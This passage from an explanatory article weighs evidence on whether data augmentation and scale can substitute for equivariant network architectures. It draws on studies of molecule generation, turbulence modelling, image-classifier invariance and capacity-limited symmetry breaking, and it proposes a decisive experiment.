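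Generating new molecules was harder. The network produced variants of a known molecule by repeatedly adding and removing noise. Nowara and colleagues compared the results with the starting molecule in its original orientation and with it rotated. The table gives the average percentage of generated molecules that were chemically stable.

| Network | Parameters | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
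| Ordinary, augmented | 111 million | 72 | 71 |
| Ordinary, augmented | 28 million | 67 | 64 |
| Ordinary, augmented | 7 million | 53 | 49 |
| Ordinary, not augmented | 111 million | 66 | 61 |
| Equivariant | 0.5 million | 41 | 41 |

Only the largest augmented network was nearly as consistent as the equivariant one. The other augmented networks were less consistent, but the differences are small compared with the spread of the results, which had standard deviations of 16 to 29 points. The equivariant network generated fewer stable molecules, but it was far smaller because larger versions took too long to train. The comparison therefore shows a practical drawback of equivariant layers, not which method is better at equal size.

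The augmented network's internal representations of rotated copies of a molecule were also quite different, even though it reconstructed the copies almost identically. Nowara and colleagues suggest that the network learns several parallel representations, which may explain why it needs so many parameters. They tested a distribution shift that rotated the molecules, but the augmentation had already covered those rotations.

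A network can also learn a symmetry from training data that hasn't been artificially rotated. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, the networks add fine detail to a coarse map of a fluid's velocity. Turbulent flow contains eddies in many orientations, so even a network trained without augmentation became more equivariant as the number of examples grew. The effect was stronger for data from the middle of a channel, where the eddies' orientations vary more than near the wall. Augmentation still reduced the remaining asymmetry, most of all near the wall.

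This study also tested natural shifts. One test raised the Reynolds number, which indicates how turbulent a flow is, about fivefold, and another used flow from the other part of the channel. The table gives the average absolute error in thousandths of the mean flow speed.

| Trained on | Network | Same flow | Higher Reynolds number | Other part of channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Ordinary | 1.9 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
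| Middle | Ordinary, augmented | 1.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Middle | Equivariant | 1.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Near the wall | Ordinary | 5.7 | 13 | 2.1 |
| Near the wall | Ordinary, augmented | 5.7 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Near the wall | Equivariant | 5.5 | 13 | 1.8 |

The equivariant network had the lowest or joint-lowest error in every test, with about a seventh of the parameters and a similar training time, but its lead over the augmented network was small. The paper describes this lead as growing under distribution shift, but the rounded figures do not support that. The lead was 0.1 in all three tests after training on the middle of the channel, and it was largest when the networks were trained near the wall and tested on the same flow. Raising the Reynolds number is not a rotation, so the transfer guarantee does not cover it, and most of the added error remained whichever network was used.

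A related study of turbulence models, *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), found that equivariance helped most when networks were small and data limited, which is usual in that field. But when the networks received data from only a single point in the flow, the equivariant version had a higher error than the ordinary ones at every dataset size tested.

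### Learned invariance on unfamiliar images

Image models provide the strongest evidence that scale can replace architecture. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, examined 410 image classifiers of many designs. The Lie derivative measures how fast a network's output starts to change as its input is transformed. For a classifier f and rotation by an angle t, it is

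d/dt f(rotate(x, t)) at t = 0

For example, if the score for "cat" begins to fall by 0.01 per degree, the derivative is −0.01 per degree. Gruver and colleagues squared the derivative and averaged the squares over images and outputs. This average is zero for a perfectly invariant classifier.

More accurate models were also more invariant to small shifts and rotations. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more shift-invariant than transformers, although convolution is designed to respect shifts. Larger networks, more data and better training recipes each improved invariance more than Zhang's blurring did. A transformer pretrained on photographs misclassified 1.14% of randomly rotated digits, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's network, but the best equivariant network misclassified only 0.68%.

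The models' learned invariance was weaker on test photographs than on training photographs, and weaker still on medical images of tissue and retinas. This gap was about the same for convolutional networks and transformers. Gruver and colleagues measured the sensitivity of the outputs on these images, not the accuracy of the labels, so their results only partly test robustness. Their convolutional networks were also not exactly shift-invariant, unlike Chaman and Dokmanić's, which stayed fully consistent under circular shifts even on unfamiliar images.

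Even with more data, a network learns only the variation that the data contain. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that training on photographs made networks more invariant to shifts and changes in appearance but less invariant to rotation. Training generally strengthened invariance to the transformations that explain differences between photographs of the same class, and weakened invariance to others. Adding more upright photographs may therefore not prepare a network for a camera mounted sideways.

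### When limited capacity favors breaking the symmetry

A network can fail to learn a symmetry even with unlimited, perfectly symmetric data. Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, show that a small model may achieve a lower loss by violating a symmetry that the task really has. For example, the inner product of two directions in space needs three products:

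x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃

A model that can compute only two products does best with something like x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, which ignores one axis. A rotation-invariant model with the same limit can only output a constant.

In general, a symmetry groups the quantities that a model could use into blocks, and an invariant model must use each block whole or not at all. Let U be the total signal in the strongest k quantities, and I the most signal that whole blocks can provide within the same limit. For squared error with noise variance σ², invariance raises the expected loss by

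(U − I) / (2σ²)

Suppose there are blocks of 1, 3 and 5 quantities, with signals of 1, 0.64 and 0.36 per quantity, and a model can use six of the nine quantities. The unrestricted model captures 1 + 3 · 0.64 + 2 · 0.36 = 3.64. The best invariant model uses only the first two blocks and captures 2.92. With σ² = 1, the penalty for invariance is 0.36.

Chlon and Chlon confirmed the formula on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare pairs of inputs. Heads trained directly on the correct similarity between directions were symmetric only at the predicted sizes of 1, 4, 9 and 16. With realistic, sharply focused attention, asymmetric heads beat every symmetric head made from whole blocks at 16 of the 20 sizes tested.

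Larger models can reduce this problem. A head of size 64 has room for the first eight blocks of three-dimensional directions, which contain most of the signal in a smooth similarity. For directions in 16 dimensions, however, the third block alone has 135 quantities. Supplying invariant inputs such as distances and angles also helps, because the head does not have to compute them. This favors invariant features on small devices. Chlon and Chlon used synthetic data with every direction equally likely and did not test a shift. In the two-product example, the error is largest for directions near the ignored axis, so a shift toward that axis would increase the asymmetric model's error.

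### An experiment that would decide the matter

Settling the question for robustness would require varying scale and coverage together and measuring accuracy under a natural shift. Wang ran a small version of this experiment. On recordings from a real robot, an ordinary network's error was 11 times as large in the worst unfamiliar orientation as in the familiar ones. The equivariant network's error did not change across orientations, even though the ordinary network was 4.5 times its size. In a simulation, Wang also made the symmetry progressively less accurate. The equivariant network's error in unfamiliar orientations rose but stayed below the ordinary network's, even when the symmetry was more than half broken. Neither experiment shows what happens in networks with billions of parameters.

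In a larger experiment on motion sensors, researchers could train networks on recordings from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people whose sensors an assistant has mounted correctly, then test them on new people who mount the sensors themselves. At each scale, they would compare an ordinary network trained with no, limited and full augmentation, an equivariant network, and an ordinary network that receives invariant features. Each would get the same training time, and network sizes would span several orders of magnitude. A second test on new people with correctly mounted sensors would separate the effect of mounting from differences between people.

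If the extra error on self-mounted sensors shrinks to the equivariant network's level as scale increases, without augmentation, then data and compute alone are enough. If it reaches that level only with full augmentation, scale can replace the special architecture, but designers still have to know the transformation and supply it. If it levels off higher even with full augmentation, built-in invariance has an advantage that scale does not remove.
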